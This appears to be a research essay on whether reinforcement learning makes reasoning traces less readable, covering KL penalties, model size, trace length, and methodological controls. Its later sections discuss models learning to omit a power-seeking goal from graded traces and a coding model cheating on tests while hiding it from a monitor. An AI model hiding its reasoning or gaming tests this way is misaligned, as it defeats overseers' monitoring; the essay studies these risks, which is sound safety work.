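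Anyone reporting that a model was trained with a KL penalty should specify which reference model was used and how often it changed. If readability levels off under a fixed reference, the penalty and the reward may be balancing each other, and the decline could resume after the next reset. Researchers who use resets should also record the divergence from the original starting model, even though training doesn't use it.

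### The SPAR coefficient sweep

The SPAR group, whose high-temperature runs produced nonsense tokens, also varied the KL coefficient while training small models with GRPO. They tried both positive and negative values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. A negative coefficient rewards the model for moving away from the reference, which they hoped would produce useful but unreadable reasoning. Some runs included the KL term only in the loss, and others also included it in the reward.

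Their charts for the sweep show accuracy on GSM8K and the share of traces containing the word "determine". These models used the word in most traces, so the group told them to avoid it and measured controllability by how much its use dropped. Models with the KL term in both places were slightly more accurate and less controllable than models with it only in the loss. A test on one word is weak evidence, and the charts don't show whether a positive coefficient made traces easier to read.

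With negative coefficients, the models often still solved the problems with clear, correct reasoning, but then filled the end of the output with random or repeated tokens. In one example, hundreds of tokens of repeated punctuation followed a correct solution. The models gave no explanation specific to the odd tokens they had just written when the group asked what they meant.

A negative KL coefficient can reward a model for adding junk after a correct solution. Suppose a clean 300-token solution is followed by 300 junk tokens, each 2 nats more likely under the model than under the reference. If the software sums the divergence over tokens, a coefficient of −0.05 turns those 600 nats into a bonus of 30, while a right answer earns only 1. If it averages over all 600 tokens, the bonus is 0.05, which still adds to the reward. Strange wording inside the solution would also earn a bonus, but it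 would put the answer at risk.

Training temperature also mattered. At a temperature of 0.3, models with a coefficient such as −0.05 often remained fully readable after two passes through GSM8K, or roughly 75,000 outputs. According to the group, a model that rarely samples unlikely tokens seldom produces the junk that would earn the bonus. That fits the formula, since RL can only reinforce what the model has already written. A model might still produce the junk in a much longer run.

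### What a penalty can protect

In theory, the penalty protects wording quite well. The model that maximises the summed objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With the KL penalty, the optimal policy raises the probability of every correct output by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same as in the reference model. In the earlier example of 16 outputs to one question, six of the ten correct ones switched languages. If the reference model writes in those proportions, the optimal policy with a small positive KL coefficient would switch languages in about 60% of its outputs. Without the penalty, GRPO could keep reinforcing the switch until every output contained one.

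Real training stops long before it reaches this ideal, and a small coefficient slows progress towards it. The penalty can still matter late in a run. When all the outputs to a question are correct, their advantages are zero and only the KL term affects the update for that question, so the wording should move back towards the reference. Recipes that discard such questions, as DAPO does, would lose this effect even if they restored the penalty.

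The quality of the ideal model's reasoning also depends on the reference. Suppose that, on a very hard problem, the reference reaches the right answer by a lucky guess once in 1,000 attempts and by sound reasoning once in 100,000. About 99% of the ideal model's outputs would then be lucky guesses. If the reference writes confusingly, the penalty preserves that confusing style.

Most importantly, the penalty measures distance, and distance is a poor guide to how much a reader loses. The figures below are for a 1,000-token trace, with the tokens summed:

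| Change from the reference | Divergence (nats) | Cost at β = 0.001 | Effect on an English-speaking reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token shifts by 0.05 nats | 50 | 0.05 | Possibly none |
| Ten names of quantities change, at 5 nats each | 50 | 0.05 | The calculation may make no sense |
| Every trace ends with 200 tokens in Chinese, as 1 in 1,000 did before | 6.9 | 0.0069 | The last fifth is lost |
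| Every trace mixes languages, as 1 in 4 did before | 1.4 | 0.0014 | Varies with the amount |

Switching to Chinese adds little to the KL penalty because the penalty compares the two models after the same preceding text. Once a trace has switched, the reference model also gives Chinese a high probability, so only the switch itself is penalized. The last row matches the rise in language mixing in Tina-Open-RS1. Even with a coefficient of 0.1, the penalty for that rise would be only 0.14.

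*ARMOR* (2026) describes a related gap in the later phase of RL, when accuracy starts to decline. With the best model so far as the reference, the KL penalty didn't prevent the decline, because it penalises outputs that are unlikely under the reference but not the loss of good outputs that the reference would have produced. The model concentrated on a few kinds of solution. Raising the coefficient to 1.0 didn't solve the problem, since it penalised all changes alike, including useful ones. Wording could narrow in the same way, with a model settling on the tersest of the styles it already had. If the reference used that style in 10% of traces, always using it would give a KL divergence of 2.3 nats.

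A fixed, readable reference model with a substantial KL coefficient should therefore make the trained model less likely to suddenly start producing nonsense, and should slow any drift that doesn't affect the reward. It protects much less against odd habits that help the trained model or that the reference already had.

### The comparison that would settle it

A useful experiment would repeat one run with several KL coefficients and score the readability of the traces at every checkpoint. Sullivan and Koller's Llama 1B on GSM8K is a good candidate because, at ordinary temperatures, its traces became harder to follow than a supervised model's. With the penalty in the loss and a fixed reference model, coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 would cover the range from no effect to almost no learning. Five seeds for each coefficient, plus five more runs at 0.1 with the reference model reset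 regularly, would make 30 runs, as many as Sullivan and Koller trained.

At each checkpoint, researchers should record accuracy, a judge's rating, and how well other models can predict the answer from part of the trace. They should also record the KL divergence from the original model in both directions, separately for the trace and the answer. Comparing runs at equal accuracy matters most, because a strong penalty can keep traces readable by preventing the model from learning. In a comparison at an equal number of steps, the penalty would then appear to protect readability.

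If runs with a KL penalty are more readable than runs without it at the same accuracy, removing the penalty is a cause of drift. If readability depends only on accuracy, the penalty merely delays the decline. If readability falls in runs that reset the reference but not in runs that keep it fixed, that would show that the choice of reference matters more than the coefficient.

An extension that needs less compute would continue training the least readable checkpoint from the runs without a penalty, this time with a KL penalty towards the original model. In the Skywork run, such a penalty reduced the divergence within one stage. Scoring the traces during this training would show whether readability recovers as the divergence falls, and how much accuracy the model loses.

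## Comparing models of different sizes

Most developers publish only the finished version of a model, so outsiders can't score traces from its earlier checkpoints. Many do publish the same model in several sizes, and comparing these requires no training. The comparison can also cover much larger models than open RL experiments do, such as Sullivan and Koller's, which used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. However, a trend across sizes doesn't necessarily show what more RL would do. Korbak and colleagues worry about legibility as developers use more compute for reasoning training, and a larger model may or may not have had more of that training.

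### Siblings differ in more than size

Developers usually change more than size when they build a larger model. Xin (2026) points out in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* that the larger models in Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 families also trained on more text. Alibaba's Qwen3 family is an exception, with 36 trillion tokens at every size. The effect of size is even harder to isolate across families. The open reasoning models listed in *Lie to Me* (2026) range from 7 to 685 billion parameters, and their training methods include RL, distillation (imitating another model's outputs) and supervised fine-tuning. Test conditions can also vary, because researchers often use the prompts and sampling settings that each developer recommends.

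Suppose a developer trains three models from the same family, with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, on 1, 10 and 100 billion RL tokens respectively, and their readability scores are 90, 85 and 80. Each tenfold increase in size might lower the score by 5 points while RL has no effect. Each tenfold increase in RL might instead lower it by 5 points while size has no effect. Or a tenfold increase in size might raise it by 5 points while a tenfold increase in RL lowers it by 10. All three explanations fit the scores exactly, but they predict that training one of these models on ten times more RL tokens would lower its score by 0, 5 and 10 points respectively.

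The third possibility is realistic because controllability behaves this way. The CoT-Control paper found that controllability rose with size in two open-weight families, though the gains tapered off, and that more RL lowered it. The tapering could mean that extra parameters eventually stop helping, or that the largest models in each family had more RL, which cancelled part of the gain from size. Family also matters, since Van Deventer and colleagues got quite different compliance rates from two 32B models. Neither the rise in controllability with size nor its fall during RL is evidence about how clearly the models write.

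### Small models that think longer

Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that, at matched capability, a smaller model that thinks longer can be easier to monitor than a larger model that thinks briefly. However, the smaller model uses more computation per answer. Suppose a large model needs a 1,000-token trace for a problem, and a model a fifth of its size needs 8,000 tokens to do equally well. If computation per token is proportional to size, the small model uses 1.6 times as much. A developer could accept the extra computation in exchange for easier monitoring.

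Comparing models of different sizes at the same capability changes size and trace length together, so it doesn't show the effect of either alone. Adjusting for length within a model family requires a baseline for each size. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tested models trained to reason more briefly and found that, where monitorability fell, the size of the drop followed how much the trace had shrunk relative to the base model's, not its absolute length. One model could write longer traces than another and still be much less monitorable.

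One likely reason for OpenAI's result is that a small model relies more on its trace. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict the final answer at different points in the trace. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, probes predicted the answer early in the trace more accurately in larger models. The gap between the probe and a monitor that read only the text was smaller in smaller models, particularly in the first half of the trace. The large model's activations often encoded an answer before its trace showed one.

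The 671B DeepSeek-R1 complicates this trend, because the gap closed faster for it than for the smaller models. The smaller models learned to reason by imitating R1, while R1 was trained with RL, so either size or training could explain the difference.

### When larger models depend on their traces more

Xin found the opposite trend on a task that no model in the study could do without writing out its steps. The model has to track four letters in four boxes through up to 24 swaps, writing out the full arrangement after each one. Xin replaces one written arrangement with a wrong but valid one, lets the model continue, and checks whether the remaining steps and the answer follow from the altered line. If they do, the model must be using the written text.

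The share of edits that models followed rose from 16–18% in the 0.6B Qwen3 models to 97–100% in the 14B ones. It rose from 27% at 1B to 98% at 12B in Gemma 3, and from 7% at 1B to 73% at 8B in Llama 3. Without written steps, no capable model did better than chance on problems with four or more swaps. On two-swap problems, accuracy without steps rose from 9% in the smallest post-trained Qwen3 model to 58% in the largest. Xin expects dependence on short traces to eventually fall on these problems, because larger models can increasingly solve them without written steps.

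Whether a larger model needs its trace depends on how hard the task is for that model. This also matters for claims about RL, since RL makes models more capable. If monitorability on a fixed set of questions falls during training, the questions may have become easy enough for the model to answer without much reasoning.

Across Xin's 25 models, the share of edits followed had a correlation of 0.99 with step accuracy, which is how often the model's own steps were right up to the point of the edit. Xin argues that size still matters beyond accuracy, because dependence rose with size even on problems where the model's earlier steps were correct. That control is incomplete because a model must also get every later swap right to count as following the edit. A model that relies entirely on its trace but makes a mistake on 3% of swaps would count as following the edit only about 69% of the time with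 12 swaps left. When capable models failed to follow an edit, they mostly reached another wrong arrangement instead of returning to the true one, as they would if they had made mistakes on later swaps.

Xin also compared base and post-trained Qwen3 models of the same size, which is necessary to separate the effect of training from that of size. From 4B upwards, the two differed by less than 0.03 when their earlier steps were correct. The one large gap, at 1.7B, came with a large gap in step accuracy (53% against 93%). But post-training includes supervised fine-tuning as well as RL, and Xin switched off the mode in which these models write long reasoning traces. The prompt also fixed the format of each step, so the experiment cannot show whether wording drifts.

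*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that parameter count does not predict how much answers depend on the written steps, and that RL-based reasoning training is the strongest predictor in its sample. In one example, a 32B R1 model was more faithful than the 685B DeepSeek-V3.2. The 32B model was presumably distilled, meaning that DeepSeek trained it to copy R1's traces and did no RL on it directly. If so, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL. According to Xin's summary, *Lie to Me* also found that training method and model family were better than size at predicting whether a model acknowledged a planted hint.

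### How far a trace helps a weaker model

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) made the largest comparison of traces from different models in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They collected 84,396 traces by giving 12 open-weight reasoning models, from 4B to the very large Kimi-K2-Thinking, the same 7,033 problems in competition maths, graduate science and law-school logic. They then tested each trace's transfer utility, meaning how much it helps a weaker model.

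One way to measure readability is to cut a trace after every third sentence and give each opening portion to a small model (Phi-3-Mini with 3.8B parameters, or Llama-3.2-1B), which continues from there and answers. The score is the small model's accuracy averaged over the whole length of the trace. If accuracy rises evenly from 20% near the start to 90% at the end, the score is 55%. A trace that skips steps leaves the small model stuck for longer and scores lower.

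GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had the highest accuracy (81%) but ranked 11th of 12 on transfer utility. NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-32B ranked eighth on accuracy and second on transfer utility. Across all 36 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39. From this, Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the best-performing models are among the least legible.

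The conclusion is too strong for the data. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 share the third-highest accuracy and rank first and third on transfer utility. The four most accurate models have an average rank of 6.0 on transfer utility, while the other eight average 6.75. Ranking the 12 models by their overall scores gives a correlation of only about −0.17. The published confidence interval for the −0.39 correlation is narrow (−0.42 to −0.36) because it comes from resampling traces, so it reflects how precisely the study measured these 12 models. Twelve models is a small sample for a claim about reasoning models in general, and the usual approximation gives a range from about −0.79 to +0.24.

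It is also unclear which traces the scores cover. According to the main text, they cover only problems that all the models solved, but according to the appendix, they cover every trace in which the reasoning model was right. If the appendix is right, a weak reasoning model's score comes only from the problems it could solve, which are probably easier for the small models too. That alone would produce a negative correlation between a reasoning model's score and its accuracy.

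Trace length is the bigger difficulty, because longer traces helped the small models more (the correlation between length and transfer utility was +0.68). On the maths problems, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 581 tokens and scored 34.7%, while Kimi-K2-Thinking averaged 2,164 and scored 60.0%. Some of Kimi's lead comes from stating the answer before the end of the trace. When the researchers left out the portions that already contained the answer, Kimi fell from first to sixth on maths.

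Roytburg and colleagues also calculate a second score, for how evenly a trace spreads the information that lets the small model succeed. This score correlates at −0.91 with trace length, so it largely favours models with short traces, while the main score favours those with long ones. When they adjusted the main ranking for length, it still agreed well with the original across the pooled datasets (0.73), but much less on maths alone (0.41).

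Transfer utility is closer to what Emmons and colleagues call coverage (whether all the steps are there) than to readability, so a terse proof in perfect English would score badly. Transfer utility is still relevant to monitoring in some domains. When Phi-3-Mini judged whether maths traces were correct, its error flags were more often right for models with higher transfer utility (correlation about 0.9). On graduate science, this relationship disappeared after adjusting for length, probably because the small monitors didn't know enough science to check the claims.

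### What the siblings in that study show

The 12 models include three pairs from the same family. For each pair, the table gives the change in transfer utility, in percentage points, from the smaller model to the larger one.

| Pair | Maths | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, 20B to 120B | −1.2 | −0.6 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3, 4B to 8B | +1.4 | +3.3 | −4.2 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 3, 12B to 27B | +1.0 | −2.7 | −1.4 | −1.0 |

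Within a family, model size made little difference to scores on average, although only the GPT-OSS pair differs in size by more than a factor of about two. Between families, maths scores ranged from 34.2% to 60.0%. The training recipe therefore seems to matter much more than the number of parameters. The recipes differ in the amount of RL, in how strongly the developer favoured short reasoning, and in whose traces the model imitated, and the study does not separate the effects of these differences.

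Models from the same family with nearly the same transfer utility can also differ in how easy they are to check. When Phi-3-Mini looked for naturally occurring maths errors, its F1 score was 0.63 on GPT-OSS-20B's traces and 0.47 on GPT-OSS-120B's. On logic puzzles, it scored higher on the larger model's traces (0.93) than on the smaller model's (0.88).

### A design that separates size from training

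An experiment could avoid most of these problems by training several sizes of one model family and saving checkpoints from each. Qwen3 is a good choice because every size was pretrained on the same amount of text and base versions are available. The 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B models would cover a roughly ninefold range in size. The 0.6B model is probably too weak. Xin tried to study the effect of pretraining tokens using checkpoints of OLMo 2, another open family, but none of them did the task well enough to give a usable result.

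Every model should get the same RL algorithm, reward, prompts and sampling temperature. Each run should stop after the same number of generated tokens, say 8 billion, with checkpoints at 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion.

Matching accuracy at the same time is harder. On the same problems, a 14B model will be ahead of a 1.7B model from the start, and after equal training it will probably still be ahead. Two sets of runs would get around this:

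- In one set, all sizes train on identical problems. Researchers then compare checkpoints that reached the same accuracy after different amounts of RL.
- In the other, they adjust the difficulty so that each starting model solves about 30% of its problems. Generated word problems with a variable number of steps would allow this without changing the style of the questions.

Three seeds bring the total to 24 runs, and the 14B model would use about half the compute. Scoring can follow the minimal protocol for a single run, with two additions. The held-out questions should include some that are too hard for any model to solve without writing out steps, and researchers should report trace length relative to each model's starting point.

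The reader models should come from outside the Qwen family, because when Roytburg and colleagues used a Qwen model as the weaker partner, reasoning models built on Qwen moved up two places on average in the maths ranking.

If readability plotted against RL tokens follows the same declining curve at every model size, the decline depends on the amount of training, not on size. If the curves line up only when plotted against accuracy, capability is the better predictor, and a large model would reach a given level of decline with less RL than a small one. The curves may instead depend on how hard the training problems were for each model, as Sullivan and Koller's account of drift implies. The second set of runs should then show similar declines at all sizes. In the first set, smaller models should drift more, unless the problems are so hard that those models barely learn.

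## Ruling out other causes of a change in readability

Even when a study follows a single model through training, outcome rewards may not be why the model's readability score fell. Trace length is the first thing to check, because RL often changes it and most scores average over the whole trace.

### How length alone can move the score

A model's average readability score can fall because its traces get longer, even if the text at every position stays as readable as before. For example, a hypothetical model's text might score 95 out of 100 in the first 4,000 tokens of any trace and 60 after that. Before RL, its traces are 4,000 tokens long and average 95. Later in training they are 8,000 tokens long, and the average is 77.5 because half the text now scores 60.

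For a trace of $L$ tokens, where $L$ is at least 4,000, the average is

$$S(L) = \frac{4{,}000 \times 95 + (L - 4{,}000)\times 60}{L} = 60 + \frac{140{,}000}{L}$$

| Trace length (tokens) | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 95 | 83.3 | 77.5 | 71.7 | 68.8 |

If traces get longer at a constant rate during training, the score falls steeply at first and then flattens towards 60, which looks like a decline followed by a plateau. If the developer then adds a length penalty and the traces shrink back to 4,000 tokens, the score returns to 95, which looks like a recovery.

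RL can make traces longer or shorter. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's outputs grew throughout its training, and *CLORE* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes long, repetitive and opaque traces as a common product of RL. In the paper's own results, though, GRPO shortened the traces of an R1-distilled 7B model on all five maths benchmarks, from an average of about 3,810 tokens to 3,080. A second 7B model, Qwen2.5-Math, wrote longer outputs on three of the benchmarks and shorter ones on two. Changes in length can therefore raise or lower a readability score, depending on how long the starting model's traces already were.

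### Scoring by position

To separate the two effects, a researcher can cut each trace into windows of, say, 1,000 tokens and have the judge score each window on its own, with the preceding window shown as context. Averaging by window number gives one curve per checkpoint. In the table, two different changes lead to the same score for the whole trace:

| Part of the trace | Before RL | After RL, only length changed | After RL, wording changed |
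|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1 to 4,000 | 95 | 95 | 77.5 |
| Tokens 4,001 to 8,000 | No text | 60 | 77.5 |
| Whole trace | 95 | 77.5 | 77.5 |

If $w_k$ is the share of text in window $k$ before RL, $s_k$ is its score, and primes mark the values after RL, the change in the average splits exactly into two parts:

$$S' - S = \sum_k w_k\,(s'_k - s_k) + \sum_k (w'_k - w_k)\,s'_k$$

The first sum measures the effect of changes in wording at fixed positions, and the second measures the effect of moving text to other positions. When only length changed, the first sum is 0 and the second is −17.5. When the wording changed, the first is −17.5 and the second is 0.

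Comparing the same window of tokens across checkpoints can still mean comparing different questions, because a trace only reaches token 6,000 if the model is still working at that point, and a model works longest on the questions it finds hard. An early checkpoint's late windows may contain only a few difficult questions, while a later checkpoint's may contain nearly all the questions. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026), which tracks how uncertain models are about the answer as they reason, compares traces from different models only when they respond to the same question. Researchers can apply the same rule to checkpoints by keeping, for each window, only the questions on which both checkpoints' traces reach that window.

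*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* also handles unequal lengths by rescaling every trace to run from 0 to 1 and sampling it at 101 evenly spaced points. Roytburg and colleagues similarly divide each trace into bins of 2% of its length, and widening the bins to as much as 20% barely changed their ranking of models. Relative position helps compare the overall course of two traces, but it would mislead here. The model whose traces only got longer would score 95 throughout before RL and 60 in the second half afterwards, as if its later reasoning had become worse. Counting tokens from the start of the trace avoids this.

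A stricter test could adapt an experiment on looping. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) cut a small model's trace just before its final loop and had the small model's larger teacher continue from there. The teacher made progress. To test readability, every checkpoint could continue the same set of 4,000-token openings, and a judge could score only the next 1,000 tokens. The scored text would then start at the same point and follow the same openings for every checkpoint. The test would probably understate drift, since a model tends to continue in the style of the text before it.

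### Whether unreadable text gathers late in a trace

No published study seems to have measured readability by position in long traces across RL checkpoints, so the 95 and 60 above are only illustrative. Several results make a decline late in the trace plausible.

Pipis and colleagues describe a trace on a competition problem that begins with a correct count of the possible pairings, then derives the same fact over and over, and finally repeats one statement endlessly. They also found that the longer a repetition goes on, the more confident the model becomes in continuing it. A model that enters a loop therefore often doesn't leave it, so loops tend to come at the end of a trace. A judge can mark down a loop even if every sentence in it is plain English. In a study by Emmons and colleagues, the judge's complaints about traces with less than perfect legibility included "repetitive and circular"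 reasoning.

Language mixing also increases with trace length. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, longer traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, had slightly more language switches per token and a larger share of text outside the question's language. This compares long traces with short ones, not the start of a trace with its end, and the long traces mostly came from harder problems.

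*Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) found that the later gains in RL come from reinforcing tokens that the model is unsure about in otherwise predictable text, especially near the end of the output. This suggests that RL changes some parts of a trace more than others, but the paper measured the model's uncertainty, not readability.

The SPAR group's runs with a negative KL coefficient produced meaningless text at the end of correct solutions, while its high-temperature runs produced nonsense between ordinary passages. Sullivan and Koller's outputs stopped at 256 tokens, so their results can't show whether legibility declines after that point.

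### Temperature and the limit on length

A sampling temperature that is too high or too low can make a trace harder to read. The SPAR group produced stray words by training at high temperatures, while Pipis and colleagues saw loops at low temperatures. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With no randomness in the sampling, the 1.5B OpenThinker3 model looped in 30% of its responses to competition maths problems, and looping largely disappeared as the temperature rose.

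Language mixing may also depend on temperature. *The Impact of Language Mixing* tested two DeepSeek models with no randomness in sampling and found that R1-Zero switched languages on 10.9% of Chinese maths problems and R1 on 27.1%, although DeepSeek had rewarded only R1 for staying in one language. The paper suggests that its sampling method may explain why this result contradicts DeepSeek's own report.

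A readability trend caused by sampling temperature will appear at one temperature and not at another. Researchers can check for this by scoring every checkpoint at two or three temperatures, including the one used in training. The maximum output length should also stay fixed. If traces grow until they hit a limit of 8,192 tokens, any readability score that depends on length will level off there.

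### Harder questions

Pipis and colleagues ranked competition problems by how often each model solved them. With no randomness in sampling, the 1.5B OpenThinker3 model looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. They offer an explanation. Suppose that at some point in a trace, the training examples take the correct next step 70% of the time and return to earlier steps 30% of the time. A model that can't distinguish the correct step from four wrong ones spreads the 70% over all five, giving each 14%. Going back is then the most likely single choice, so a model that always takes the most likely choice will keep going back.

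Difficulty is also closely tied to length. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that on hard problems, a 4B model from NVIDIA's Nemotron family either finished in fewer than 2,000 tokens and was right 88% of the time, or wrote 10,000 to 25,000 tokens and was right 0.6% of the time. When length and success are this closely linked, adjusting readability scores for length largely adjusts them for success too.

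The obvious control is to use the same questions at every checkpoint, but that isn't enough if the study scores only traces that led to correct answers. Emmons and colleagues have a good reason for this filter, which is that a confused trace on a failed problem reflects the model's limits more than its writing. The filter still lets the difficulty of the scored questions change during training, because a better model solves harder questions. Suppose there are 100 easy and 100 hard questions, and correct traces score 95 on easy ones and 75 on hard ones at every checkpoint:

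| | Easy solved | Hard solved | Average score of correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 80 | 5 | 93.8 |
| After RL | 95 | 50 | 88.1 |

The average falls by 5.7 points because the model improved. To control for this, a study can report the average over questions that both checkpoints solved, as well as the average over all questions.

A change in the training mix is harder to control for, since it can change the model's writing directly. If a developer moves from arithmetic to long coding tasks halfway through a run, readability may change at that point because of the new tasks rather than the additional RL. Separating the two effects requires a second run that keeps the original mix.

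### What the model had learned before and between RL stages

Many open RL runs start from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Such models can show the effects of their teacher's RL and also have faults the teacher lacks. The 1.5B OpenThinker3 model looped in 30% of responses, while QwQ-32B, its teacher, looped in 4%. Pipis and colleagues conclude that the student had learned imperfectly from its teacher. Further RL on a distilled model may correct some errors from distillation, so its traces may become clearer for a while even if RL on a model that was not distilled would make them less clear.

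If the starting model was distilled, it should have an unusually low score at step 0, or its traces should already be full of the teacher's phrases. Sullivan and Koller avoided this problem by starting from base models, but RL then partly teaches the model to stop after the answer. Running the same RL on both kinds of model would show how much of a trend depends on the starting model.

Supervised training between RL stages causes a similar difficulty in comparisons across releases. *The Impact of Language Mixing* gives these figures for four related models on Chinese versions of 500 maths problems:

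| Model | Latest kind of training | Problems with a language switch | Switches per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 1.98 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning and RL from human feedback | 8.8% | 0.36 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Outcome RL | 77.4% | 7.22 |
| QwQ-32B | Outcome RL | 29.2% | 6.20 |

Supervised examples are mostly in one language and human raters prefer that, so language mixing drops in the second row. According to the paper, the fall between the last two rows may come from a language constraint that the developer added, rather than from more RL. The size of the fall also depends on the measure. Fewer than half as many problems contain a switch, but those that do contain about 21 switches each, compared with about 9 in the preview model.

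A developer who has the checkpoints can measure readability immediately before and after each supervised stage and mark those stages on the plot. An outsider comparing releases usually can't, and release order is a poor measure of how much RL a model has had. A new release may also use a new base model with different pretraining, or a new architecture, which can change how much of the reasoning appears in the text.

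### Choosing checkpoints

Researchers often keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy. Sullivan and Koller chose theirs using 128 held-out problems, which gives a standard error of about 3.7 points at the RL-trained Llama's accuracy of 23%. If a run's true accuracy stays flat from step 1,000 to step 2,000, the checkpoint with the highest measured accuracy is close to a random pick from that range. When two runs are compared at their best checkpoints, one may therefore have had twice as much RL as the other. Sullivan and Koller's second comparison, at similar accuracy, only partly guards against this.

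To support a claim about a trend, a study should publish the scores for all its planned checkpoints. A curve that combines one checkpoint from each of several runs is a warning sign.

### The judge

A judge model used through a developer's service can change without announcement. To detect this, a study can set aside a few hundred traces and rescore them alongside every new batch. If their average score shifts by three points, the judge has changed, because the traces are the same.

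Judges may also handle long text badly, though I found no measurement of how this affects readability ratings. A judge that skims the end of a 20,000-token trace would miss gibberish there, so its ratings could level off while readability was still falling. A judge that loses track of long text might rate it lower, which would look like a decline in readability.

Emmons and colleagues tested their judge on text they had deliberately made harder to read. They rewrote a clear solution to a chemistry problem in increasingly flowery and then nonsensical language, ending in random characters, and adjusted the judge's prompt until its scores matched their own. They then damaged a larger set of real traces, for example by encoding them, translating them into an invented language or swapping words for unrelated ones of the same grammatical type. Legibility scores fell from nearly 100% to between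 0% and 50%. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge gave similar results on undamaged traces, although two models from one family could make the same mistakes. Wu and colleagues averaged three judges' estimates of how much of a trace is illegible.

Those tests show that the judge detects severe damage throughout a trace. When readability changes as traces get longer, a more useful test would insert the same garbled 200-token passage near the start, middle and end of long, clean traces. The judge should lower the score by the same amount in each case. Having the judge score equal-length windows separately removes most of the effect of trace length.

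### Traces that were graded by accident

The argument that outcome RL doesn't constrain the wording of a trace assumes that the reward doesn't depend on the trace. Large developers have sometimes violated this assumption by accident. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that language models used as graders had been able to read the traces during part of the RL for several released models. This account comes from *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation that saw an early draft of the disclosure and suggested changes.

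OpenAI found the problem by building a system that detects trace grading and running it on past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the outputs. OpenAI argued that the harm was probably small, mainly because access to the trace had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI also repeated the training run for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found the same monitorability. In separate experiments, several properties of the traces did not change after various amounts of RL with graded traces. All but one of those experiments involved more affected outputs than any released model had.

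Redwood mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. It still worries that both tests could miss a small effect. OpenAI's comparison could show only that graders with and without access to the trace agreed about as often as two graders without access with slightly different prompts. If the two graders without access disagree 3% of the time, the test can't rule out an extra 1% of disagreement from reading the trace.

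Redwood then asks how much training such an effect would amount to. If the run generated ten trillion tokens, which is a guess, 1% of the affected outputs, which are 1.5% of the total, is 1.5 billion tokens. By the rough token counts used earlier for open runs, that is about as much text as Xiong and colleagues' whole 800-step run. In another of Redwood's scenarios, a model mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected traces and the grader marks down only those. Redwood puts this at 1.5 in 10,000 of all outputs, but the correct figure is 1.5 in 100,000, or 150 million tokens. That is less than a third of the upper estimate for one of Sullivan and Koller's runs on a 1B model. For this scenario, the lower figure weakens Redwood's suggestion that the affected RL would still exceed almost all published research on damage to monitorability, though the model being trained is far more capable.

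The scenario matters because the model would stop mentioning the goal while its monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood puts the chance that the grading taught models to leave out such things at around 3%. It says that even then, a monitor would probably still catch harmful actions, and the larger loss would be of evidence about the model's aims. OpenAI's case also depends on trust, since some of its claims rest on evidence it didn't share. Redwood says the post would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI had reported selectively.

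Anthropic has had the same problem. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of traces to the reward during the training of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error affected far fewer episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training.

None of this evidence measures readability directly, and grading could make traces either more or less readable. A grader that rewards tidy explanations would make traces tidier if it could see them. A frontier model's readability might then hold steady because of the grading, and a reader would wrongly conclude that outcome RL doesn't make traces less readable. The best control is to repeat the training run with the trace hidden from the grader, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4 Instant. Even then, some pressure on the trace remains, because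 rewards on the final answer can also affect the trace, and developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of earlier models whose traces were graded.

### When grading the trace does harm

Earlier experiments on trace grading gave mixed results, with models hiding their reasoning in some and staying clear in others. A framework from 2026 tries to predict which will happen before any training takes place. It divides the total reward into an outcome reward, which depends only on the final output, and a trace reward, which depends only on the text of the trace. The outcome reward pushes the model to carry out whatever reasoning earns it. The trace reward only affects which words appear. Harm depends on whether the same text can satisfy both and still describe the reasoning accurately:

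| Relation between the rewards | Meaning | Example | Predicted effect on monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| In conflict | Text that scores well can't describe the reasoning that the outcome reward requires | A coding model earns reward by cheating on tests, and a monitor penalises any mention of cheating | Falls |
| Orthogonal | Some text satisfies both | The model earns extra reward for writing in capital letters | No change |
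| Aligned | Writing text that scores well makes the model reason better | The trace reward penalises unsound steps | Stays high or improves |

In the first row, the model can keep its reward only by cheating without saying so, whereas in the second it can say openly that it is about to cheat and still keep the reward.

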